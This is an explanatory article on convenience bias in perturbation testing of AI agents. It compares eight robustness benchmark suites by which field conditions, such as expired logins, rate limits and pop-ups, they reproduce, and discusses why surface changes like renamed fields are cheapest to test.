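# Convenience bias in choosing perturbations for testing the robustness of AI agents

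## What is a perturbation test for an AI agent, and what is convenience bias?

An AI agent is a language model that completes a task for someone in steps, using tools, web pages or other software. For example, an agent that books flights searches a timetable, reads the results, holds a seat and confirms the booking. Its environment is everything it acts on, such as the search tool, the airline's database and the customer's account, and the state these are in at the time. An agent that books flights correctly in the laboratory may fail when its environment changes, so testers change the environment on purpose and watch what happens. A deliberate change to the environment or to the agent's instructions is called a perturbation.

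Some changes take much more work to produce than others. Renaming a field in a flight record takes a few lines of code, while reproducing a login that expires halfway through a booking requires a working login system. Convenience bias means choosing test conditions because they are easy to produce, giving too little weight to how often they occur in real use and how much harm they do. The name parallels convenience sampling in survey research, where interviewers question whoever is easiest to reach.

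### The paired run and its score

A perturbation test is a pair of runs. The tester gives the agent a set of tasks in the ordinary environment and counts the successes, then gives it the same tasks with the perturbation in place and counts again. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured 15 models this way and scored each one as

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{perturbed}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}},\ 1\right)$$

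where each Acc is the share of tasks the agent completed. If the agent completes 80 of 100 bookings in the clean run and 60 with the field names changed, it scores 60/80 = 0.75. If it happens to complete 84 in the perturbed run, the ratio is 1.05 and the cap brings the score back to 1.

Dividing by the clean rate usefully separates robustness from ability, but an agent that falls from 40 bookings to 30 also scores 0.75, so readers need the clean rate alongside the ratio. Agents' results also vary from run to run when nothing has changed. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the models' randomness setting at zero wherever the models allowed it, and the outcomes still differed. A small drop may therefore be noise. The cap lowers a lucky perturbed run's score to 1 but leaves an unlucky run's loss in full, so an agent that the perturbation does not affect will average slightly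 under 1. Small task sets make this worse. The airline set in their study had 26 tasks, after they dropped 24 that other researchers had found to contain errors, so one lost booking changes the success rate of a single pass by almost four points.

Each run also needs a grader, which is the program, answer key or judge that decides whether the agent succeeded. The airline tasks come from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark whose grader compares the final database with the state it should be in. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a set of scheduling, travel, support and shopping tasks, similarly checks that the right reservation exists, its status is "confirmed", and the passenger's name is correct.

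This kind of grader only works if the task still has its old solution after the perturbation. Solvability requires only that the agent can still complete the task. Gupta distinguishes a temporary rate limit, after which a retry can succeed, from a hard one, in which the service suspends the account. An agent's failure to book a flight through a suspended account is no evidence about its robustness, unless the grader gives credit for noticing and reporting the suspension.

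### A renamed field and an expired login

Rabanser and colleagues print an example of what their code does to a flight record.

| | Clean run | Perturbed run |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | `flight_number`: HAL123 | `flightNumber`: HAL123 |
| Departure | `scheduled_departure_time_est`: 14:00:00 | `scheduledDepartureTimeEst`: 2:00 PM |
| Booking | `status`: confirmed | `status`: CONFIRMED |
| Wrapping | none | an outer `status`: success, with the record nested under `data` |

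The flight, its time and everything else a traveller would care about are unchanged. The code also renames the parameters that the agent fills in when it calls a tool, then translates them back before the call reaches the database, so the old answer key is still correct. This is a surface perturbation, a change of form that preserves the meaning and the correct outcome. It is not quite trivial for the agent, because the wrapping adds a second field called `status`, and an agent that reads the outer one learns that the query worked but nothing about the booking.

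Now suppose the records look the same as before. The agent is holding a seat on the 2 PM flight, but its login expires a few seconds before it tries to confirm the booking, so the server rejects the request. The agent has to work out that the problem is the login, not the flight, and sign in again, perhaps with a code sent to the customer's phone. It also has to check whether the seat is still on hold and whether the payment went through before the rejection, or it may book the seat twice. If someone else has bought the seat in the meantime, the correct outcome has changed, and the agent should offer another flight or go back to the customer.

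Field conditions are circumstances that agents meet in real use, such as expired logins, slow pages, pop-ups, rate limits (caps on how many requests a client may send in a given period), other users editing the same record, and prices or settings that drift over weeks. Rabanser and colleagues mention authentication faults when they outline their set-up, but none of the seven fault types in their detailed protocol involves authentication. Gupta acknowledges that his tasks lack the authentication and live data of production systems.

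### What testers took from software engineering

Software testers developed most of the methods for perturbation testing, and raised most of the concerns about them, well before AI agents existed.

Metamorphic testing is the idea behind surface perturbations. Testing a program normally requires knowing the right answer, but often nobody does. For example, it is hard to confirm that a route through a large network is the shortest. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, instead checked a program's answers against each other. The shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A if every road runs both ways, and swapping two rows in a system of equations must not change the solution. Applied to agents, the principle is that the outcome should stay the same if the meaning of the request does. Gupta judges the outcome by the final state of the system rather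 than the agent's wording, so a request to fly "tomorrow" and a request with the date spelled out should result in the same reservation. Chen and colleagues also required that each new test take less time to construct and check than the program takes to run. The method has therefore favored quick tests from the start, though this requirement concerned computing time rather than programmers' hours.

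Fault injection means making a tool or service fail on purpose during a test. The tester's code sits between the agent and its tools and sometimes returns a timeout, a server error or a truncated reply instead of the real answer. In Rabanser and colleagues' protocol, each call has a 20% chance of a fault, most often a timeout.

Chaos engineering moves fault injection from the laboratory to large systems that are already serving customers. In *Chaos Engineering*, Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) describe how they practise it at Netflix, where a program called Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours. To test whether viewers can do without the bookmark service, which lets them resume a film, they would make its requests fail for a small share of users and compare how many streams that group and a control group start per second.

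Netflix's engineers also had to choose which faults to inject. Basiri and colleagues write that engineers testing their own code strongly tend to focus on the "happy path", the run in which nothing goes wrong. The rule in *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, the online summary of the method, is to rank events by potential impact or estimated frequency. Convenience bias departs from that rule by favouring events that are easy to inject.

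An operational profile records how often each operation or condition occurs in real use. Briand (2010), in *INF4290 SRE*, a set of lecture slides on software reliability engineering, explains that a profile is needed because anyone who wants to make statements about reliability in the field has to test under similar conditions. With a conventional booking site, engineers can count what users do. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents have no such fixed profile, because an agent may run into web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when designing it. This makes convenience bias harder to measure than to define, since measuring it means checking whether perturbations are chosen out of proportion to how often they occur, and for agents that frequency is mostly unknown.

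### One injected error or a system with a memory

Effort affects how testers simulate a condition as well as whether they simulate it. For the expired login, an easy simulation intercepts the confirmation call and returns "session expired" once. The next call succeeds whether or not the agent has signed in, so an agent that only repeats the call passes. This is a one-shot imitation, which reduces a field condition to a single injected error or delay and keeps no state between calls.

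The version that takes more effort gives the test environment a login session with a time limit. Once the session expires, every call fails until the agent signs in again, and retrying doesn't help. The hold on the seat expires separately, and the seat then goes back on sale. This is a stateful reproduction, meaning that the condition has its own rules and history, and the agent's actions change what happens next. A test coverage table could mark "authentication" as tested for either version.

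Rabanser and colleagues' fault injector imitates real faults only crudely. In their published pseudocode, when a call draws a fault, the wrapper around the tool retries up to three times, pausing for a fraction of a second between attempts, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovering. All three attempts fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, and 20% of calls draw a fault, so the agent sees an error on about 2% of its calls. (Their text describes the agent as doing the retrying, so the code they ran may differ from the pseudocode.) Rate limits are one of the seven fault types, but the injector doesn't count the agent's requests. The chance of recovery depends only on the attempt number, so an agent gains nothing by slowing down. Gupta's injector also makes a new random draw for every call.

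Basiri and colleagues describe a failure at Netflix that a scheme like this would miss. A service returned a temporary error, a cache stored it by mistake, and other clients that made the same request also received it. Netflix can learn a lot from injecting simple faults because its real caches, queues and servers produce the consequences. A small simulated airline has no such systems, so an injected error has no consequences unless the tester writes them.

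Not every perturbation needs to be stateful. A single injected error reproduces a brief network timeout fairly well, because the timeout clears on the next attempt and hardly depends on earlier events. But most of the difficulty of conditions like expired logins and rate limits comes from what happened earlier, and a single error leaves that out.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

To say that agent testing suffers from convenience bias is to make three claims:

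1. Tests lean towards cheap perturbations.
2. Cost explains the lean.
3. The lean gives a wrong picture of how reliable agents are.

Each of these claims can be true even if the next is false. In principle, we could find out whether tests favour changes that are easy to make by counting the conditions that testers cover and comparing them with the conditions that agents meet. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their set of perturbations is narrow and lacks, for example, reorganised databases, new API versions and changing document layouts.

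Even if testers do favor perturbations that are easy to make, they could have reasons other than convenience. They may want to vary one thing at a time, so that they know what caused a failure, or reuse earlier researchers' perturbations, so that their results are comparable. They may also believe, perhaps rightly, that field names and date formats change all the time in practice. Researchers seldom state their motives in print, but Rabanser and colleagues come close when they call their format changes a "tractable proxy" for broader changes in the environment. But "tractable" could refer to the answer key staying valid as much as to the time saved.

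Even if testers favor some perturbations because they are easy to make, their results may be sound, because a change that is easy to make can still be hard for the agent to handle. Rewording the customer's request is about the easiest perturbation to make, and Rabanser and colleagues had another language model do it. Most of their models scored near 1 when the team reformatted records or injected faults, but rewording separated strong models from weak ones. Gupta also reworded requests and added clutter to them, and one model's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. If the agents that fail on easy-to-make changes are also the ones that fail on expired logins, the easy-to-make changes are a decent substitute for testing with expired logins. If they aren't, the results would be just as misleading had testers chosen those changes out of habit.

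How much convenience bias misleads also depends on the operational profile, meaning how often each condition occurs in real use. In an invented example, an agent completes 80% of bookings in clean conditions, 78% with renamed fields, and 40% when the login expires partway. Testers who only rename fields will report a robustness score of 0.975 (78/80). If logins expire in 1% of bookings, the agent's overall success rate is 79.6%, and the reported score is accurate enough. If they expire in 25% of bookings, the rate falls to 70%. Some of the extra failures may be double bookings, which cost the customer more than a booking that was never made, but the success rate doesn't distinguish between them.

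## Which conditions do current robustness tests cover?

Researchers publish lists of the perturbations in their robustness tests, so anyone can check the first claim, that tests favor perturbations that are easy to apply, by counting them. The count below covers eight test suites from 2025 and 2026, taken from a hand-picked list of candidates with no systematic search for others. These suites are therefore a convenience sample too, and the results apply only to them.

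### Eight suites and ten conditions

The two suites described in the previous section, by Rabanser and colleagues and by Gupta, both inject faults into tool calls and reword the customer's request.

Two more benchmarks test an agent on one tool call at a time. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) alters the tools, the request, the tool's reply or the report of how the call went. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies 22 types of change, including typos and server errors, to 199 tasks from five older benchmarks.

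Two other tests use longer tasks. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite the user's messages or the tools' replies during a run. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) edits the request, the procedures the agent should follow, its earlier conversation and its tool descriptions.

The last two run agents in a web browser. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) places a proxy between the agent and existing test websites that can delay pages, replace them with errors or insert pop-ups without changing the agent or the site. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated pipeline to build ten websites and runs every task on a clean version and six altered ones.

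The table leaves out two suites that Xu and colleagues mention, because a one-sentence description is not enough to fill in a suite's ten cells. AgentHijack adds visual disruptions and environment errors for agents that operate a computer, and ToolMaze tests recovery from failing tools.

Each cell records what was tested in a paper's reported experiments. Cells in the first three columns are "yes" or empty, because a change such as renaming a field has no history to reproduce. The other seven columns cover field conditions, and their cells distinguish one-shot imitations from stateful reproductions. A stale value counts as one-shot. Reordering includes moving page elements and nesting records at a different depth. Errors include failed clicks and truncated replies, but a reported timeout counts as a delay.

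| Suite | Renaming | Reordering | Values or formats | Errors | Delays | Rate limits | Pop-ups | Logins | Simultaneous users | Slow change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | one-shot | one-shot | one-shot | – | – | – | – |
| Gupta | yes | yes | yes | one-shot | one-shot | one-shot | – | – | – | one-shot |
| Wang and colleagues | – | – | yes | one-shot | – | – | – | – | – | – |
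| Xu and colleagues | yes | – | yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | one-shot |
| Zheng and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | one-shot | one-shot | – | – | – | – | one-shot |
| Zhou and colleagues | yes | – | – | one-shot | one-shot | one-shot | – | one-shot | – | one-shot |
| Kara and colleagues | – | – | – | one-shot | one-shot | – | stateful | – | – | – |
| Bai and colleagues | – | yes | yes | one-shot | – | – | stateful | – | – | – |
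| **Suites out of 8** | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Some cells in the table are judgement calls. Gupta's "schema drift", a mismatch between API versions, is classified as renaming. The last column uses the loosest criterion, since it includes any out-of-date value, such as an obsolete workflow that Xu and colleagues leave beside the current policy.

Some researchers describe conditions that they don't test. Kara and colleagues list "too many requests" among the errors their proxy can return, but used a general server error in their experiments. Gupta defines a heavy fault profile with account suspensions and cascading failures, but tested only a fault-free setting and a milder profile that includes neither.

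### What the counts show

The eight suites fill 37 of the 80 cells. They cover 15 of the 24 surface cells (63%) and 22 of the 56 field-condition cells (39%), so by a simple count they lean towards surface changes. The gap would be wider if rewording the request had its own column, because six of the suites, all but the two browser ones, change the request.

The lean toward surface perturbations is weaker than the case for convenience bias might suggest. Seven suites test errors, more than test any other condition in the table, including surface perturbations. Five suites simulate delays, three simulate rate limits, and both browser suites include pop-ups.

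The stronger pattern is in how the tests simulate field conditions. Of the 22 filled cells, 20 are one-shot imitations, and the two stateful ones are both pop-ups. For delays, Kara and colleagues actually hold a page back for ten seconds, or hold back the scripts that make its buttons work. Gupta returns a message that the tool has timed out, as do Zhou and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues write a timeout into a record of the call. An agent that only reads about a timeout never has to decide how long to wait. Rate limits have a similar problem. The limit in Zhou and colleagues' suite applies to the agent's first tool call, before the agent has sent enough traffic to justify a limit.

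The test in the only filled cell for logins is close to the easy simulation of an expired login described earlier. Zhou and colleagues answer the agent's first call with one of the codes a web server uses to reject a user who hasn't signed in or lacks permission. They then score the agent's next move, giving full credit for calling the correct tool again and none for stopping and reporting the problem. Reporting the problem is often the right response to a real permission error, so the scoring could reward a bad habit here.

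Pop-ups can respond to what the agent does. Kara and colleagues insert a pop-up with a button that leads to a malicious site, so what the agent clicks determines what it sees next. Bai and colleagues vary the prompts and logic of their pop-ups, which the agent has to deal with before it can go on. Such stateful conditions are fairly easy to build because each fits in one window and browsers already handle clicks.

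A cell can be empty because the condition makes little sense for that suite, not just because it was inconvenient to test. Agents that call tools directly have no page for a pop-up to cover, so most of the tests where a pop-up makes sense are in the two browser suites. A suite that works at the level of network traffic has little reason to rename database fields. The percentages above count all such cells as gaps and weight every condition equally, although some conditions occur far more often than others.

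The choice of columns also has a lot of influence over the result. Gupta, Zheng and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues each print a table comparing their suite with others, and in all three tables only the authors' own suite has every box filled. The ten columns here came from a list of conditions chosen in advance to contrast easy changes with hard ones. A table with separate columns for server errors, timeouts, truncated replies and dropped connections would make current tests appear to cover field conditions much better.

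Researchers also sometimes misdescribe one another's work, so the cells follow each team's account of its own suite. For example, Bai and colleagues describe WAREX as an analysis of outcomes that cannot intervene in the environment, but WAREX is a proxy that Kara and colleagues built to intervene in it.

### How the testers chose their conditions

Four of the teams derived their lists of perturbations from a description of how an agent works. Zheng and colleagues follow the stages of a tool call. Bai and colleagues divide each step into perceiving the page, choosing an action and carrying it out. Xu and colleagues combine each of the four things the agent reads with three kinds of fault (missing, redundant or incorrect information), which gives 12 families of perturbations. Zhou and colleagues use the parts of a standard mathematical model of decision-making under uncertainty, such as what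 the agent observes and how its actions change the world.

Organising tests by the agent's parts makes it easy to see where a failure started, but it may also explain some of the empty columns. A diagram of the agent has a place for "the reply was wrong" but none for "a colleague edited the booking while the agent was reading it", although the agent sees both as a reply that doesn't match what it expected. A team can therefore test every part of its diagram without ever including a second user. If this explains some of the gaps, part of the bias comes from how researchers organise the problem, regardless of how much effort each test takes.

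Some teams did look at what happens in practice. Wang and colleagues examined a large set of logs of people using agents and kept the types of noise that were both common and harmful. Five came from users, such as contradictory instructions, and five from tools, such as missing data. Of the eight suites, this one comes closest to having an operational profile, but neither logins nor rate limits are among its ten types. Perhaps they were rare in the logs, or they may fall under the broad category of "execution failures", which includes services the agent can't reach.

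Kara and colleagues justify their three web failures with four studies of how websites fail, but the studies date from 2005 to 2011, before most of today's web applications existed. Zhou and colleagues cite a reported software bug or a published study for each type of change.

Even when a test uses the right kinds of noise, the amount may differ from what agents meet in real use. Wang and colleagues tuned the instructions for their noise-writing model to lower a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable, then used the same instructions to test every model. GPT-5.2's success rate on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, fell from 81% to 72% with noisy users and to 61% with noisy tools. Because the noise was tuned to lower performance, success would probably fall less in ordinary customer service.

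The timing of a perturbation can also matter, and a table of conditions can't capture it. Wang and colleagues found that, for most of the models, noise in the middle of a run did more harm than noise near the beginning or the end. They suggest that agents are cautious at first and have few choices left at the end, but in between treat whatever they have read as settled. Zhou and colleagues inject every runtime error at the first call, which makes the comparison between models fair because they all meet the error at the same point. If the pattern that Wang and colleagues found holds more widely, this also makes the errors look less harmful than they would be halfway through a booking.

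### ToolRobustBench: a large test in a closed world

ToolRobustBench shows both the value and the limits of perturbations that are easy to run. Zheng and colleagues wrote 40 small tools that run on the tester's machine and cover areas such as weather, calendars, email, shopping and databases. They used 16 of these tools in the main experiments. The tools are deterministic, so a valid call with the same arguments always produces the same output.

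In one task, the user asks for the metro route from a hotel to an exhibition. The agent must choose the route tool over a similar one that only estimates travel times, fill in the start, destination and means of transport, and report the result, a 9 km trip that takes 22 minutes. Because the output never varies, the team knows the right answer for every task and can score the agent with a program.

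The perturbations fall into four families with 14 types between them. The team can give the route tool an opaque internal name, or make the descriptions of neighbouring tools nearly identical. It can bury the request in irrelevant detail. It can drop or corrupt fields in the tool's reply, and it can accompany the reply with a timeout or contradictory records of earlier attempts. Each type comes in a light, a medium and a heavy version. Seven models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted 48 tasks in every version, plus four sets of clean runs, which gives

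$$7 \times [(4 \times 48) + (14 \times 3 \times 48)] = 15{,}456$$

recorded runs with at most one perturbation each. The team's headline number therefore includes 1,344 clean runs, and 14,112 runs had something changed.

| What the testers changed | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% |
| Tool names and descriptions | 91.8% |
| The user's request | 77.3% |
| The report of how the call went | 68.8% |
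| The content of the tool's reply | 45.5% |

Success also fell with severity, from 86.9% under light perturbations to 72.4% under medium and 49.1% under heavy ones. The families ranked in the same order for nearly every model, and no model reached 60% success when the tool's reply was damaged. Human annotators checked 140 of the runs without seeing the automatic scores, and their judgments of success matched those scores in about 90% of the comparable cases.

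Surface perturbations can be harmful. Renaming a tool and changing the format of its reply are both easy to do, but their effects differed widely. Success was still 93.0% after a tool was renamed, but fell to 46.0% when the fields in its reply were renamed, reordered or re-nested. Rabanser and colleagues, however, made much the same change to flight records and found that it hardly affected most models.

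The difference may come from the grading. Rabanser and colleagues' grader checks the final database, so an agent that understands an odd-looking record can still book the right flight and pass. Zheng and colleagues require the agent to recover the clean result from the damaged reply and match it. This step may be hard in itself, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in only 75.0% of the clean runs that serve as the baseline for damaged replies, against 97.9% or more in the other three clean sets.

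The hardest type was missing evidence, where the testers removed fields from the reply, and success fell to 14.2%. To check whether these tasks were still solvable, Zheng and colleagues asked an annotator whether the answer could be worked out from each of 60 damaged replies. It could, at least in part, for all 20 light versions, 14 of 20 medium versions and seven of 20 heavy ones. The models did worse, with only one of 48 heavy tasks having a successful run by any of the seven models.

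The team concludes that the failures don't come from systematically unsolvable tasks. That is reasonable for the light version but doubtful for the heavy one, where most of the sampled replies no longer contained the answer. Even without the missing-evidence type, the other three types of damaged reply average about 56%, still lower than any other family.

The runtime family is the part of the suite closest to field conditions, but the agent only reads a written record of what happened. It has to decide whether the call succeeded, whether a retry could help, what kind of failure it was, and which result should stand. Models judged correctly whether a retry made sense in 94.9% of cases, but picked the right final result in only 73.8%. They never had to carry out the retry. An agent that can label a timeout as retryable may still overload a struggling server with retries or make the same payment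 twice.

Zheng and colleagues also combined perturbations, which is rare in these suites. They chose five pairs, such as an irrelevant distraction in the request together with vaguer tool descriptions. At medium severity, agents succeeded on 44.8% of tasks with both perturbations, compared with 62.1% under the harder perturbation of each pair alone. At heavy severity, the success rates were 20.0% and 29.2%. The exact numbers deserve little weight because each combination has only 16 tasks per model and severity, and the team left out pairs on which nearly everything failed. The lower success rates still matter for coverage, because problems often occur together in real use.

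The suite includes tools for revoking a login session and replacing an API key. But each task is a single step and a valid call returns a fixed output, so no later call can fail because the agent revoked the wrong session. A tester scanning the list of tools might mistakenly think the suite covers logins.

### What the authors say they left out

Most of the teams acknowledge these gaps. Zheng and colleagues write that real services add "authentication, rate limits, stateful side effects", along with vendor-specific error messages and long tasks whose steps depend on one another. They expect their general findings, such as the weakness in reading damaged replies, to carry over. They are less sure of the runtime results, which they consider specific to their local setting, even though that part of the suite comes closest to field conditions.

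Gupta notes that external APIs are missing too, along with the authentication and live data mentioned earlier. Xu and colleagues applied each perturbation alone and leave "compound or evolving noise" to future work. Wang and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for agents with asynchronous tools, whose results can arrive later and out of order. None of these statements mentions other people using the same system, the one condition that no suite covers, though the caveat about asynchronous tools comes closest.

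The reasons given for the gaps differ, but both concern control over the test rather than cost. Zheng and colleagues chose local tools because live services change from day to day, which would make the scores impossible to reproduce. Zhou and colleagues say that runtime errors are "hard to inject cleanly" into longer conversations, where the agent is already calling tools and reading their replies.

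The cost that papers mention is usually that of running the models, not of building the environment. Wang and colleagues used a quarter of the tasks from each scenario in their two interactive benchmarks to keep the evaluation affordable. Xu and colleagues report results on 25 of the 79 tasks in one of their benchmarks because not all 12 perturbed versions of the other tasks finished within the computing budget. Such a budget limits how many tasks and variants a team can run, whichever perturbations it picks, since testing a renamed field uses model time much as testing an expired login does.

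## Why are renaming, reordering and value shifts the easiest to test?

A perturbation is easy to build when a program can undo it before it reaches the database. Rabanser and colleagues changed the τ-bench airline tasks in this way, and their appendix describes the procedure in enough detail to show why it saves work.

### Translating between the agent and the database

The team left the airline's database and booking functions untouched and put a translating program between them and the agent. When the agent looks up or changes a reservation, the test runs as follows:

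1. The program rewrites the tool's description, so that the agent sees the parameter `reservation_id` as `reservationId`.
2. The agent calls the tool with the new name.
3. The program changes the name back and passes the call to the original function.
4. The function reads or edits the record as it would in a clean run.
5. The program rewrites the reply on its way to the agent. It renames the keys, reformats times, dates and status values, and wraps the record in an outer layer.
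6. When the conversation ends, the original grader compares the database with the original answer key.

The program works at three strengths. The published results use the medium one, which produced the flight record shown earlier.

| Strength | What the program changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | naming style | `flight_number` becomes `flightNumber` |
| Medium | naming style, value formats, wrapping | 14:00:00 also becomes 2:00 PM |
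| Severe | all of the above, plus abbreviations, altered nesting, irrelevant text and noise in replies | `flight_number` becomes `flt_no`, and the cabin `basic_economy` becomes `Y` |

The value shifts in the table change only how a value is written. Moving the flight to 4 PM would take no more typing, but it would make the answer key wrong for a customer who asked to leave before three. Reordering has a similar limit. Programs look up a record's fields by name, so a tester can shuffle them freely, but shuffling a list of flights sorted by price removes information the agent may need.

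The method also depends on testers controlling the environment. Rabanser and colleagues ran a second benchmark, GAIA, in which agents answer general questions by browsing the live web and reading files. GAIA has no airline database that testers could put a translator in front of. The team's program reformats search results, adds headers and footers to web pages, and edits the question. For example, it puts "What is the population of Paris in 2024-01-15?" in lower case, writes out the date, and adds "please" and "thank you". The environment score on GAIA therefore partly measures how the agent responds to a reworded request, which the team also scores separately.

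### Where the savings come from

The biggest saving is in grading, because the old answer key stays valid for every airline task.

Solvability is also easy to prove. Suppose the calls $a_1, \dots, a_n$ solve the clean task, and let $\varphi$ be the renaming. Then $\varphi(a_1), \dots, \varphi(a_n)$ solve the perturbed task, because the program applies $\varphi^{-1}$ to each call before it reaches the database. The same proof applies to every task in the benchmark.

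It only proves that a solution exists, though, and the agent still has to find that solution. The program reads 05/06/2024 in American format, as 6 May, but an agent could reasonably read it as 5 June. Airlines commonly use Y for ordinary economy, so an agent that follows this convention could apply the wrong rules to a basic-economy ticket. Some changes at the severe level therefore affect more than form.

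Paired runs are also easy, because both start from the same database and a renaming rule involves no clock or second user. If the agent does worse in the perturbed run, the cause is either the new format or the agent's run-to-run variation, which testers can estimate by repeating both runs.

The same function works for every task. A rule that turns `snake_case` into `camelCase` applies to any key in any record, including records added to the benchmark later.

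Finally, the translator needs no new infrastructure because it runs alongside the benchmark, without accounts, a web server or waiting. Rabanser and colleagues allow five minutes for each τ-bench task, so a half-hour login session would never expire unless the testers simulated a clock. Their research agenda says that testing agents over hours or days would require new infrastructure for persistent environments, realistic patterns of interruption, and scores that credit partial progress.

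### What each field condition gives up

Field conditions lack some or all of these advantages. The table rates a stateful reproduction of each condition. The ratings are judgements, and a tester who already has the right system running would rate some cells more favourably.

| Field condition | Old grader works | Task stays solvable | Runs can be paired | One function covers all tasks | No new infrastructure |
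|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-ups | kept | kept | kept | kept | at risk |
| Slow pages | kept | at risk | at risk | kept | at risk |
| Rate limits | kept | at risk | at risk | kept | at risk |
| Expired logins | at risk | at risk | kept | at risk | lost |
| Slowly changing data | lost | at risk | at risk | lost | lost |
| Simultaneous users | lost | at risk | lost | lost | lost |

Among other perturbations, pop-ups come closest to being as easy to test as renaming, reordering and value shifts. One program can insert the same window into any page, and the task stays solvable as long as the agent can close it. But the tester needs web pages to work with.

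A single program can also delay every page, but the delay may use up the time allowed for the task, and waiting times vary with the machine and the network. A counter in front of every tool can impose rate limits, but a fast agent hits the limit more often than a slow one, so two agents given the same test face different perturbations.

Testing how an agent handles an expired login requires a working sign-in and credentials that the agent is allowed to use. If the hold on a seat lapses while the agent signs in, the right outcome may change, and a sensible agent may fail under the old answer key.

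When the data change over weeks, the answer key goes out of date, so the tester needs a copy of the data for each date and a matching set of answers.

Simultaneous users take the most work to test. A second customer who edits an unrelated booking has no effect on the test, so for each task the tester has to write a conflicting edit to the record the task depends on, timed so that it matters. The correct outcome then depends on who acts first, and that order can differ between two runs of the same agent.

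These ratings roughly fit the coverage count in the previous section. None of the eight suites includes simultaneous users, the condition that loses the most, and the only stateful reproductions are pop-ups, which lose the least. We would expect this if the effort of building and checking a test influences what testers include, but eight suites is a small sample, and the match doesn't show why testers made their choices.

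### Solvability as a filter

A team that requires every perturbed task to stay solvable has to have some way of knowing that it is. In AgentNoiseBench, Wang and colleagues write the requirement as a formal constraint on the tuning described earlier. The instructions for their noise-writing model, $\theta$, come from solving

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}\big(A_{\text{ref}},\, G(x;\theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{I}_{\text{solvable}}\big(G(x;\theta)\big) = 1$$

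Here $x$ is a user's message or a tool's reply, and $G(x;\theta)$ is the noisy version. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}$ is how much the noise lowers the performance of a strong reference agent, $A_{\text{ref}}$, and the indicator $\mathbb{I}_{\text{solvable}}$ is 1 if the agent can still complete the task. When describing this method, Wang and colleagues define the condition but give no procedure for checking it.

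The difficulty of the check depends on the type of noise, as the paper's examples show. A customer asks exactly how many suitcases a reservation allows, and the flight tool's clean reply gives one bag in economy. The paper shows a noisy version of this reply for each of its five types of tool noise.

| Type of noise | What the tool returns | Is "one bag" still in the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant information | the record plus log numbers, timestamps and a debugging note | yes |
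| Misleading signals | one bag, with a remark that similar passengers often bring extra bags free | yes |
| Incomplete response | one bag, with the cabin and fee fields missing | yes |
| Erroneous output | three bags, first class, and a flight number | no |
| Execution failure | a "service unavailable" error | no |

A tester can confirm that the task can still be solved after redundant, misleading or incomplete replies like these by reading a single reply. For the other two, the tester has to know what happens in the rest of the run. After the service error, the task can be solved only if a later call succeeds. After the false record, it can be solved only if another tool gives the true figure and the agent has a reason to look. Nothing in the false record suggests an error, since three bags are plausible for a first-class passenger, so an agent that reports "three" may just have trusted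 the evidence it was given.

Wang and colleagues include both of the harder types, so a solvability rule doesn't exclude difficult conditions by itself. But it makes some conditions much easier to defend than others, which probably pushes teams with limited time towards obviously harmless changes. This is an inference from the rule, not something Wang and colleagues report.

Experiments also can't always settle whether a perturbed task is still solvable. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, execution failures cut the score of Z.ai's GLM-4.6 from 0.41 to 0.05, but GPT-4.1's score only fell from 0.33 to 0.30. The questions might still have been answerable through the tools, or GPT-4.1 might have remembered some of the answers. An agent may fail a solvable task or succeed when the intended route is closed.

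The requirement also rules out conditions like the suspended account mentioned earlier, where the agent should stop and report the problem. Testers who want to include those cases have to write new answer keys.

Wang and colleagues leave two harder kinds of tool noise to future work: failures that come and go over time and errors that occur only under particular conditions. Both are common in real systems, and with either one it is hard to certify in advance that the agent can still finish the task, because that may depend on what it did earlier.

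### What testers say about their reasons

Published papers offer little evidence about whether test designers favour surface changes because they take less work to build. Researchers describe the tests they ran, but seldom the ones they considered and dropped, or how long those would have taken to build. Interviews with test designers, or their planning notes, would be better evidence.

The most direct statement about convenience in the papers discussed here is still Rabanser and colleagues' phrase "tractable proxy". In the same sentence, they also give a diagnostic reason, testing whether agents "rely on brittle assumptions about input formatting rather than understanding content". They don't indicate there whether convenience or diagnosis mattered more.

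Elsewhere, the team writes that better benchmark design could allow a fuller test of this kind of robustness, which suggests that the existing benchmarks limited what they could do. But they also defend format changes as realistic. Their example is a flight database that returns its fields in one order on Monday and, after a system update, in a different order with a new date format on Tuesday. If interfaces change this often, a tester with an unlimited budget would still include renaming and reordering.

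Saving effort is also hard to separate from scientific control, because the same design achieves both. Keeping the old answer key saves the work of writing a new one and removes the risk that a mistake in the new key will look like a failure by the agent. Other teams say they left out live services for reasons of control, as the previous section described, but they would probably have said so even if they had also wanted to save effort.

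### What a renamed button can reveal

The best argument for surface perturbations is that they can distinguish, as harder tests can't, an agent that scores well because it understands what its tools do from one that has memorised the names and formats it met in training. Both look identical on the original interface.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents for which memorisation is a real risk in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*. In trajectory fine-tuning, developers train a model to imitate trajectories, which are recorded runs of a strong model completing tasks in an environment. They often then test the trained model in the same environment, with the same action names.

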